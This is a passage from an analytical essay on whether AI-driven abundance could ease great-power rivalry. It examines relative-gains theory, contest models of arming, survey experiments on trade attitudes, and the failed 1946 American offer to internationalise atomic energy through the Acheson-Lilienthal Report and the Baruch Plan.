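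The aircraft case concerned the FS-X, a fighter that Japan had planned to develop on its own. RAND's *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* describes how American officials began pressing Japan in 1985 to work with them on modifying an existing American fighter instead. They wanted the two countries' weapons to work together and Japan's limited defence budget to serve the alliance. They also wanted to prevent the growth of a Japanese arms industry that could support a more independent foreign policy. After the two governments agreed to modify the F-16, critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that the project would give Japan the skills to compete with American aircraft makers. In 1989, the new Bush administration reopened the terms, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms, and restricted Japan's access to sensitive software.

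In the satellite case, Washington threatened trade sanctions over Japan's policy of buying satellites from its own manufacturers while they learned to compete. In 1990, Japan agreed to open its purchases of non-research satellites to foreign bidders. In the high-definition television case, electronics firms and their allies in government warned that Japan would dominate the new sets and then the chips and displays inside them. They asked for large federal subsidies, but the White House refused because it did not believe government should choose which industries to support.

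Mastanduno found that concern about Japan's relative gains entered the policy debate over all three industries but prevailed only in aircraft and satellites. Since the rival and the administration were the same in every case, neither can explain the difference. The American officials who worried most about Japan did not always have the authority to act, and some who had it held the free-market view that another country's success was no reason for alarm. A coefficient like k is therefore more useful for describing a government's decision than for predicting it.

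The satellite case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Opening the Japanese market promised American manufacturers more sales, so a government interested only in absolute gains might have demanded the same thing. The FS-X is more persuasive because the critics were willing to risk an agreed project with an ally over what Japan might learn from it. Even so, relative-gains concerns changed the terms of cooperation without preventing it. The United States demanded a larger share of the work and kept some technology back, and the two countries built the aircraft together.

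### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted for the sake of argument that states seek relative gains and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. He concluded that it is a serious obstacle between two states, although much less so if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle shrinks further when there are more than two states.

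Grieco's equation can show how concern for relative gains changes a game. In Jervis's two games, with the same payoffs as before, a state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0, while mutual restraint gives each state 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the stag hunt. Under the equation, racing alone is worth 5 + 5k, because the racer also values the gap between the two payoffs. Once k exceeds 0.2, this is more than 6, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This is why Snidal thought relative gains gave realists a good reason to describe international politics as a prisoner's dilemma.

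Cooperation can still survive if the states meet repeatedly and punish any cheating by racing in every later round. They then need a sufficient chance, after each round, that there will be another. (These figures are illustrations rather than Snidal's own.)

| Sensitivity, k | Chance needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Chance needed in the original stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 1 | 78% | 44% |
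| 2 | 86% | 64% |

Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder in both games, but states that started in a stag hunt can cooperate even when they are much less certain of future dealings with each other. A larger reward for mutual restraint therefore helps even states that care about relative gains to cooperate, provided that the reward for racing alone does not rise correspondingly.

To see why the number of states matters, suppose A and B make an agreement worth 100 to A and 150 to B, while a third state, C, gets nothing. If A watches B and C equally closely, it compares its 100 with their average gain of 75. A has fallen behind B but moved ahead of the average, so it accepts however large k is. If A refused to trade with B, it would lose its lead over C. When there are many states, one that turns down profitable agreements risks falling behind all the others that accept them.

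Snidal allowed that relative gains might still shape cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest. AI comes close to this exception. If A gives B's gains 90% of the weight and C's only 10%, it compares its 100 with a weighted average of 135 and refuses once k exceeds about 2.9. That is not much higher than the threshold of 2 when B is the only other state. The United States and China each have many trading partners, but in AI each worries mainly about the other, so the nearly two hundred other countries do little to reduce their concern about relative gains.

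The same reasoning suggests that if two leading countries feared that others might catch up, the easiest agreement for them would be one through which both could gain relative to the rest. Such a bargain would reduce rivalry between the two, but it might do little for the countries left out, which would have their own reasons to resist it.

### When a lead can become conquest

Grieco and Snidal both build a concern for relative gains into a state's preferences, while Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* assumes that each state wants only to maximise what it ends up with. In Powell's model, the states first choose whether to cooperate in trade, which may benefit one more than the other, and can then fight. A state that has gained more from trade has a better chance of winning a war. If the losses from fighting are small enough, it will attack, and its partner,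 foreseeing this, will refuse a trade agreement from which it would otherwise have profited. The same agreement becomes possible if the losses are large, because the stronger state would then not attack.

In a simplified example, suppose the agreement again gives A 100 and B 150, and the two will later split a further 2,000 equally if they stay at peace. A war would give the winner all 2,000. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the gains from trade, so B would have a 60% chance after the agreement. Without the agreement, the two would be equally strong, and neither would attack, because an even chance of 2,000 is worth no more than a certain 1,000 and war has a cost.

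| Cost of war to each side | What B expects from attacking | B's choice | A's total with the agreement | A's total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | Attack | 800 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 900 | Keep the peace | 1,100 | 1,000 |

When war costs 100, A turns down a gain of 100 because B's larger gain would lead to an attack. When war costs 300, A accepts. Only the cost of war has changed, and A does not care about B's gains for their own sake in either case. An observer who used Grieco's equation would nevertheless infer that A's k was above 2 in the first case and below 2 in the second.

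B also benefits from sharing its gains. If it pays A 20 out of them, its chance of winning a war falls to 52%. With war costing 100, attacking would then bring B only 940, less than the 1,000 it gets from peace. A can therefore safely accept the agreement, and B ends up with 1,130 instead of the 1,000 it would have had if A refused. The side payment works here by making a future attack unprofitable, so B has to pay before it has the chance to attack. A promise to pay afterwards would not solve the commitment problem.

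Unlike in Grieco's equation, the size of the gains matters in this example, but larger gains can either help or hurt cooperation. If the immediate gains from trade grow a thousandfold and nothing else changes, A accepts even though it expects an attack, because it has already gained far more than it can lose. If the later 2,000 also grows a thousandfold, while war still costs 300, B attacks and A refuses. If the cost of war grows a thousandfold too, A accepts again. Abundance from AI would therefore support cooperation if it made war more destructive to the winner's own wealth, or if states could enjoy most of the gains before anyone could seize the rest. It would undermine cooperation if AI made the cost of conquest low while greatly increasing what the winner could seize.

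War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that, by Powell's reasoning, they should be able to accept a wide range of unequal agreements. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI therefore supports Drexler more than it may seem to. If AI allowed one state to disarm a nuclear power without suffering much damage, concern for relative gains would return even if neither government had become more jealous or ambitious.

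Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, apply similar reasoning to economic conflict. In their model, globalisation shifts power between two states and can tempt one to start a preventive trade war. Some trade barriers can keep the peace by reducing what either side expects to gain from such a war. The states give up part of the benefit of trade to keep the rest. This may be one way to understand American controls on chip exports to China. A limited agreement on AI could make sense for the same reason, even if a more ambitious one would make both countries richer.

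### The 1993 exchange

Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases, this time without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out important reasons for a state to be sensitive to relative gains. Powell defended the value of comparing different assumptions about what states want and the constraints they face.

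The cases that Grieco and Mastanduno studied give some support to Grieco's criticism of Powell. No official in Brussels feared an American invasion, and critics of the FS-X did not expect a war with Japan. If states worried about relative gains only when they could fight without heavy losses, that worry should have been absent from both relationships. Officials may have feared milder harms, such as dependence on foreign suppliers or a weaker position in later negotiations. Powell's reasoning is consistent with these fears if a state can turn a lead into bargaining power without a war. Nuclear weapons do much less to deter that kind of pressure, so states that are safe from conquest could still compete a good deal over how gains are divided.

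In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) went on to argue that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause, because a state's concern for relative gains results from its security situation, including how easily others can attack it. Researchers who assume that this concern (k) is high or low have therefore assumed what they most need to explain. The objection is convincing for states that worry about relative gains out of fear, but it does not apply to states that value rank for its own sake.

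The cases can therefore help identify the conditions that made American officials worry about Japan's gains in 1989, and assess whether AI will ease or worsen those conditions. The officials' worry is not evidence that states have a permanent trait that will defeat any future bargain.

### What citizens want

Survey experiments can vary a rival's gain while holding one's own country's gain constant, a comparison that is almost never possible with historical cases. They measure the attitudes of ordinary people rather than governments, but those attitudes matter because unpopular agreements are harder to keep. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked 2,350 Americans about a proposed trade policy. They randomly told each respondent that the policy would have one of three effects: create jobs in both countries, create American jobs but cost jobs in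 the partner country, or cost American jobs but create jobs in the partner country.

Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Only 22% supported the policy when it would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. But as long as Americans gained, the effect on foreigners made no difference on average. Support was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale in the two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

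The average hid opposite preferences. People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while those below the median preferred the one that helped both countries. The half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps employment in other countries and hurts it in America also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Mutz and Kim present these results as a desire for relative advantage, but they also found that respondents believed Americans gained more when the partner lost jobs, even though the stated American gain was the same. Some respondents who seemed to want the partner to lose may therefore just have assumed that its loss benefited America.

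The design also mixed a concern for relative gains with a willingness to harm people. A later experiment separated the two. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2022) describes that experiment as the closest to its own. It surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some respondents considered removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Learning that the Chinese would gain significantly more than Americans reduced support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. When the other country was unnamed, the drop was only 0.29 points, which could have been due to chance.

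Other respondents considered import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. Learning that Chinese losses would exceed American gains reduced support by 0.57 points, and the drop was 0.80 points for the unnamed country, although a person who wanted the largest possible lead should have liked the policy more. Many respondents said they did not want to make other people suffer. They wanted their country to gain more than China when both gained, but were reluctant to get ahead by doing serious harm. An AI agreement that makes both countries richer would be a shared gain of this kind, where respondents did care who got more.

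Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people become more sensitive to relative gains when their country is losing its lead. In the winter of 2020–21, they showed 1,900 American and 2,494 Chinese respondents different forecasts of their country's economic position and then asked about a trade agreement. The figures below are average support on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Forecast | American support | Chinese support |
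|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country falls behind an unnamed partner | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | About 0.6 |

Average support among Americans fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points, and even the lowest average stayed slightly positive. The paper describes these as drops of 43% and 86%, but percentages are misleading on a scale with zero in the middle. The averages exclude the 27% of the American sample who answered "don't know". A forecast that respondents' own country would pull ahead of an unnamed partner made no significant difference in either country.

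The lowest American figure came from respondents who read about decline and about China together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects or establish that people fear decline most when the rival is China. The Chinese results suggest that naming the rival had a large effect by itself. Chinese respondents who learned that their country would overtake the United States were less willing to trade with it than those who saw no forecast, although the theory predicted the opposite. The published version, *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), still concludes that citizens of a rising power are more supportive of cooperation. The comparison between rising and declining relative to an unnamed partner supports that conclusion better than the one naming China and the United States.

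It is often hard to tell from surveys whether people want an equal share or want to be ahead. *The Politics of Trade*, a review of a book by Mutz, notes that Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun attribute similar findings to a concern for fairness. If they are right, a more equal division would win over many people who now seem competitive. The same review reports that Canadians are less competitive about trade than Americans, so neither attitude is universal.

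The evidence on AI itself comes mainly from opinion polls. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same proportion rated how concerned they would be if China led at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry is about China in general.

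Americans who want to lead may still want to cooperate. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority favoured cooperation and engagement with China. China Daily (2025), a state-run newspaper, reported that 53% favoured that policy and 44% favoured actively limiting China's power. *Pacific Dialogue*, from Beijing Review, which is also state-run, reported that 62% named avoiding a military conflict as a top goal and 58% named keeping America's edge in high technology. None of these questions covered how much wealth people would give up to stay ahead, which is what k measures.

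## Why a richer world need not arm less

Two states can arm heavily against each other even if neither cares about being ahead. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals split resources between production and arms, and their arms decide who gets the goods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the economist Jack Hirshleifer much of the credit for the approach. Their simplest model is useful for testing Drexler's hope because it shows what happens to arms spending when both sides grow rich.

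### An arms race without jealousy

Suppose two states each have resources R. State 1 spends g₁ on arms and uses the rest to produce goods, and state 2 does the same with g₂. No court protects either state's goods, so each receives a share of the total equal to its share of the arms:

State 1's goods = g₁/(g₁ + g₂) × (2R − g₁ − g₂)

More arms bring state 1 a larger share of a smaller total. If each state has resources R and spends g on arms, one more unit of arms raises state 1's share by about 1/(4g). The total is 2R − 2g, so state 1 gains (R − g)/(2g). It also loses half a unit of goods, its share of the one unit that went to arms instead. The gain equals the loss when g = R/2. Each state therefore spends half its resources on arms and ends up with R/2 in goods, although both could have had R if neither had armed.

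Multiplying R by a thousand leaves the share devoted to arms at half. Diminishing returns make no difference, because the level of arms that brings a state the most goods also brings it the most satisfaction, however it values them. It also doesn't matter whether AI improves the production of weapons or only of civilian goods, as long as it helps both states equally.

Unequal progress does change how much each state arms. Suppose AI makes state 1 four times as good as state 2 at producing civilian goods, but no better at producing arms. State 1 then gives up more goods for each weapon, so it buys fewer. State 2 buys twice as many as state 1 and takes two-thirds of everything. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) compares this with the steppe peoples who repeatedly conquered richer settled states, though Skaperdas notes that the pattern does not always hold. The effect would probably be weaker with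 AI, which is likely to improve the leading state's weapons too.

### If the loser gets nothing

In a war, the loser may lose everything. The next table assumes that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the arms and that it values goods by the satiable function x/(x + 1), where x is the amount it consumes. Its figures are illustrative, not published results. The third column also assumes that the states cannot bargain and that arming has no downside except the goods given up for it.

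| Resources of each state | Armed share if arms divide the goods | Armed share if the winner takes all | Armed share if they can settle instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 47% |
| 10 | 50% | 82% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 98% | 33% |

Without bargaining, states that are a thousand times richer spend almost everything on arms, and the winner consumes only about 44 units out of a possible 2,000. Each state gives up goods it would hardly miss to improve its chance of having any at all. The cause is satiation rather than diminishing returns in general. If the value of goods to a state grew with their square root, which never levels off, states would spend two-thirds of their resources on arms at every level of wealth.

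This is awkward for Drexler, whose argument is strongest when states are easily satisfied. But he assumes that they can choose a fair share over a fight, as they can in the last column. There, the states still arm first, but then divide the goods by a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. Extra goods mean much more to whichever side has less, so under this rule rich states split the goods more equally. At the highest level of wealth, having twice the rival's arms raises a state's share from 50% to only about 59%. With so little to gain from arms, the states put a smaller share of their resources into them as they grow richer.

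Abundance can therefore push arms spending up or down, depending on whether rivals expect to settle.

### Settlements and the future

Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that rivals usually have good short-term reasons to settle, since war destroys goods and its outcome is uncertain. How much settling reduces arming depends on how they divide the goods. If each side's share matches its chance of winning a war, both still put half their resources into arms. If they split equally whatever they save by avoiding war, arms matter less as war becomes more destructive. In their model, where states value goods in proportion to the amount, each side then puts a third of its resources into arms if war would destroy half the goods, and 9% if it would destroy 90%.

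States that care enough about the future may reject these settlements. In an example from Skaperdas, two states share 100 units of goods in each of two periods and must each spend 20 on arms. Settling leaves each with 30 per period. War in the first period destroys 20 units and gives each state an even chance of winning the remaining 80, which is worth 20 after arms. But war also eliminates the loser, so the winner gets all 100 units in the second period and needs no arms. An even chance of that is worth 50, compared with 30 from settling again. A state therefore does better by fighting if it gives the second period more than half the weight of the first.

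If AI will make the second period a thousand times richer, and arms costs rise in proportion, a state gains from going to war as long as it gives the second period at least one two-thousandth of the weight it gives the first. The prospect of future wealth can therefore be a reason to fight before that wealth arrives.

The example is pessimistic because it assumes that war does no damage to later wealth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also analyse a version in which it does. If states weigh both periods equally and arms are as effective as in the first example, war is the better choice unless it destroys at least 20% of resources. If the second period is a thousand times richer, the threshold rises to only about 33%. A war between nuclear powers would almost certainly destroy more than that, but a quick, bloodless seizure of control might not.

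### Less decisive weapons

Arms spending also depends on how strongly an advantage in arms affects the outcome. Contest models represent this with a decisiveness exponent, m, which turns state 1's share into g₁ᵐ/(g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ). Each state then spends mR/(1 + m) on arms.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arms | Armed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% |
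| 0.1 | 52% | 9% |

Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than medieval feudal levies. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that a rough balance between independent rivals lasts only if m is low enough and incomes stay above a minimum. Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) finds the opposite when each rival is a group whose members can leave the fighting to others.

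Jervis's article on the security dilemma gives a fuller account of what makes weapons dangerous. It describes four possible worlds, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states alarm one another and may strike first | Peaceful states still alarm one another, but can usually make themselves safe |
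| **Weapons can be told apart** | Aggression is tempting, but offensive weapons give warning of it | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

### Drexler's defensive world

Drexler argues that AI could move the great powers from the top left of this table to the bottom right. AI would design defensive systems, automated factories would build them in enormous numbers, and inspections would confirm that they could not be used to attack. If he is right, wealth would make states safer, because each could buy more protection without making the others feel less secure.

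Defence would have to work against every serious kind of attack, since a rival blocked in one area can turn to another. A missile shield, for example, does nothing against an engineered pandemic. Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made a dangerous organism, though he recognises that such intervention could be dystopian. Rivals would also have to allow each other's monitoring, or a shared system, into their laboratories, which is a lot to ask of states that don't yet trust each other.

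Telling defence from attack is harder still. An interceptor can protect a city, but a state that strikes first can also use it to stop its victim's weakened retaliation. AI that finds software flaws can help to repair or exploit them. Inspectors would therefore have to assess a state's whole arsenal and the software that controls it, and check again after every update. The forum discussion *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* accepts that defensive build-ups have usually been difficult to distinguish from offensive ones, but suggests that better verification could change this.

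Inspectors would also have to notice cheating in time. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that build weapons round by round and stop when neither could win by secretly building for one more round. They stop after one round if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, after three rounds if it needs one and a half times as many, and after eleven if it needs only 1.1 times as many.

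Once states are rich enough to afford the build-up, their wealth does not affect how many weapons they build before stopping. A state a thousand times richer would need no more weapons than before and would spend a far smaller share of its income on them. But the number needed rises with the amount a state can build before its rival reacts. If AI let factories turn out a thousand times as many weapons in that time, each state would need a thousand times as many to feel safe. Faster inspection could offset this, so Drexler's plan requires AI to speed up verification at least as much as it speeds up weapons production.

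Both powers would also need to complete their defences at about the same time. A state that completed a reliable shield first could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival might strike before the shield was ready. Sharing designs would help, but a state would be reluctant to show a rival how its shield worked.

### Arms that buy influence

States also arm to get their way in disputes they never intend to fight over, such as the status of a territory or the rules of trade. Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* considers this motive alongside deterrence. Arms discourage an attack on a state's own territory and also improve its bargaining position on other issues. If defences made both countries safe from conquest, neither would need arms to deter an invasion, but both might still want them for bargaining.

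Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend Fearon's model to cover wars as well as peace. In a simple version, arms levels are fixed and the two states split disputed issues equally in peacetime. Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year, the disputed issues are worth 20 in total, the rival's territory is worth another 20 to a conqueror, and war costs the winner 10 a year from then on. Victory would be worth 130 a year, because the winner would no longer need arms. If peace requires 10 a year in arms, it is worth 100, and a state that cares mainly about the long run attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds 77%. If peace requires 40 a year in arms, it is worth only 70, and a 54% chance is enough. Peace is therefore more fragile when it requires more spending on arms, because each side can hope to end that spending by winning a war.

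If war cost the winner more than 40 a year in the first case, neither side would attack, even if it were certain to win. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have this effect, as long as each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

The main finding of Bressler and colleagues is that as attackers gain an advantage, states first become worse off and then better off. States do best when defence is so strong that peace requires few arms. They do worst in the middle, where they arm heavily and their wars are long. When attack is very strong, wars are more likely but tend to be short and decisive, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. Bressler and colleagues point to the unification of China in 221 BC and of Japan around 1600, which ended long periods of war between smaller states.

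This is a poor argument for welcoming offensive weapons, and Bressler and colleagues advise caution. Japan in Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary in Serbia in 1914 and Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 all expected quick victories and got long wars. The average payoff also obscures the fact that the loser gets nothing from then on. For Drexler, the more useful lesson is that arms spending could rise before it fell on the way to a defensive world. If attack has a large advantage at first, improving defences would move the powers through the middle of the range, where extra arms make the most difference to who wins.

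Growth would weaken the motive to arm for influence only in disputes over resources. Drexler concedes that grievances over religion and ethnicity would remain after scarcity ended.

### Wealth that is hard to take

War is less attractive when it would destroy or disrupt the wealth an attacker hopes to capture. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) examines when two states can live in peace with no arms at all, given that either might secretly arm and attack. If an attacker could seize everything, a war between equally rich states would have to destroy at least half of all output to deter such an attack. If half of each state's output were impossible to seize, destroying a third of all output would be enough. These fractions stay the same however much the two states produce.

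Abundance might help keep the peace if it came mainly from skilled people or from software that stops working under occupation, but it would help less if it came from data centres and automated factories that a conqueror could keep running. In the 2021 model, peace is also easier to sustain between states of similar wealth, because a much poorer state has little to lose and much to seize. Transfers from rich to poor states can make peace possible under a wider range of conditions, but only where states of similar wealth could already have kept the peace unarmed.

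Trade has a similar effect, since states usually lose it when they fight. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that arm and then choose between war and a settlement that lets them trade. If war is destructive enough, peace holds even with little trade. If war is only moderately destructive, trade can still preserve peace, provided the countries make sufficiently different goods. When their goods are too similar, only an armed peace is possible, and it holds only if one country is much richer than the other. Equal rivals arm more heavily, so each would save more on arms by eliminating the other.

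Drexler's vision has a drawback that he does not weigh. A country that can make at home what it now imports has less reason to fight over foreign resources, but it also has less trade to lose by going to war. The net effect depends on which change matters more to the countries concerned, and for two large powers of similar strength it may be the decline in trade.

### What countries have spent

Contest models that put half of all resources into arms do not describe the modern world, and the prediction that satisfied states will spend nearly everything on arms is far off. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that world military spending has fallen considerably as a share of GDP since the end of the Cold War, to a little over 2%. American military spending fell from about 9% of GDP in 1968 to a little over 3% in 2023, while income per person more than doubled.

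The simplest models leave out much of what holds military spending down. Fearon objects that they give states no choice about whether to attack, so either war is certain or arms automatically divide the goods. In practice, states can usually choose peace, and nuclear weapons make war a terrible alternative. Much modern wealth is hard to seize, and many of the richest countries are allies that do not arm against each other. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) adds that the cost of conflict varies greatly with legal protection, the strength of the state and social norms. International norms are weaker than domestic law, but they still make conquest costly.

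Military spending can fall as a share of GDP without falling in absolute terms. Adjusted for inflation, the American military budget was, if anything, larger in 2023 than in 1968. This fits Fearon's model of deterrence, in which states need a certain amount of arms rather than needing to spend a certain fraction of their income on them. China's record fits the simple contest model better. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has spent around 2% of GDP on its armed forces since the mid-1990s, so its military budget has grown many times over along with its economy.

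Fear seems to explain the changes in military spending better than income does, so the declines do not show that wealth itself reduced the desire for arms. World spending fell most sharply when the Soviet threat disappeared, and it has risen again as relations with Russia and China have worsened. In 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, although most of them were far richer than they had been during the Cold War.

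After an economic expansion on the scale Drexler describes, even a small share of the world's income could pay for an enormous arsenal. If the world became a thousand times richer and still spent 2% of its income on arms, its annual arms spending would be twenty times today's annual world output.

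## Offers to share atomic energy, 1946 to 1970

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to hand the whole technology to an international body, which would develop its peaceful uses for everyone, if all other countries agreed not to build bombs. This is probably the closest a leading power has come to offering to share a revolutionary technology with its main rival. The offer failed, but a smaller bargain lasted, in which the nuclear powers gave civilian technology to countries that accepted limits on its use.

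### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, and the best known of them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants at first expected only to list options, but after less than two months they unanimously recommended a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

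The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that a treaty outlawing atomic bombs would be worthless by itself, and that adding inspections would not help much. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner meant to do with it. The report proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, created under the United Nations, should control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

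This solution suited a technology that depended on a few unusual materials. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), which discusses proposals for an AI agency modelled on nuclear ones, notes that nuclear energy relies on a limited range of known methods and on particular materials, which some countries have much more of than others.

Countries could keep the activities that the consultants considered safe. These included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, unsuitable for bombs without difficult processing. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the fuel would have to come from the Authority's own plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe stations, so about half of all atomic power would stay under international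 control.

The consultants (Barnard and colleagues) valued the peaceful benefits largely because these would make control work better. They thought good scientists would not want to join a mere police force, which they compared to Prohibition enforcement squads, but might join an organisation that was building something new. They also thought staff who ran reactors would recognise new ways of cheating. The benefits sounded modest. A panel of scientists quoted in the report expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them, and thought the research uses would probably be worth more than the power.

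The plan would start with raw materials, move on to production plants, and reach explosives last. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, although Acheson's committee acknowledged that production would eventually have to stop. The committee estimated that the first secrets the United States would need to reveal might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reassured Americans that the bomb plants would remain on their soil throughout, and that if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read it too.

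### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan, set out in his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and most of its powers but allowed managerial control of dangerous plants as an alternative to ownership. Baruch's main addition was punishment, which the consultants had deliberately avoided along with the related question of the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He wanted fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

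Bernard Baruch opposed any veto over punishing violators because a country that seized an Authority plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate in the Security Council would use up much of that time. He also warned that the public had overestimated the safety of denatured fuel. He was right about plutonium, since nobody has found a practical way to make the plutonium from power reactors useless for bombs.

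Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft convention. The Marxists Internet Archive reproduces it, along with a more detailed Soviet proposal of June 1947. The two governments disagreed on almost every practical point.

| | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them; under the 1947 proposal, international inspectors visit |
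| American bombs | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months of the convention taking effect |
| Violations | International penalties, with no veto | National criminal laws; the Security Council handles violations by states, with the veto intact |
| Peaceful uses | The Authority promotes them and supplies safe materials | Countries do their own research and exchange information |

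At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could block it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, though talks continued into 1948.

### Why the offer failed

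Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists, give up its uranium and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and trust that effective controls would follow. Both plans had a commitment problem, because whichever side got what it wanted first would then have had less reason to do its part.

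According to the record of the UN Security Council's 106th meeting (1947), Gromyko defended his order of steps that February by arguing that countries had already banned poison gas and could ban atomic weapons just as quickly, while experts worked out the controls. The comparison was weak because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let countries keep stocks of it, so they could retaliate if an enemy broke the rule. A country that had destroyed its atomic bombs could not retaliate in kind. But Gromyko's complaint that the American plan put off a ban indefinitely was fair, because Washington would have had a large say in deciding when the controls were good enough.

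The veto was an obvious obstacle, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in an organisation where it had few friends. But giving way on the veto might not have saved Baruch's plan, since punishing a great power would have meant war however the vote went. The Soviet government also rejected international ownership, a separate issue from the veto. It softened its position on inspection, however. In July 1946, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported Gromyko as saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, but a year later his government proposed inspectors with access to any atomic plant.

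Soviet documents suggest that this change was partly for show. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of October 1946 in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Within weeks, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and approved a proposal for inspection bodies. He had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko's account, though given forty years later, fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

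Soviet spying made the American offer less valuable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so Stalin already had much of the knowledge that the proposed Atomic Development Authority was supposed to release in stages. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the consultants were still writing the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and made Americans less willing to share.

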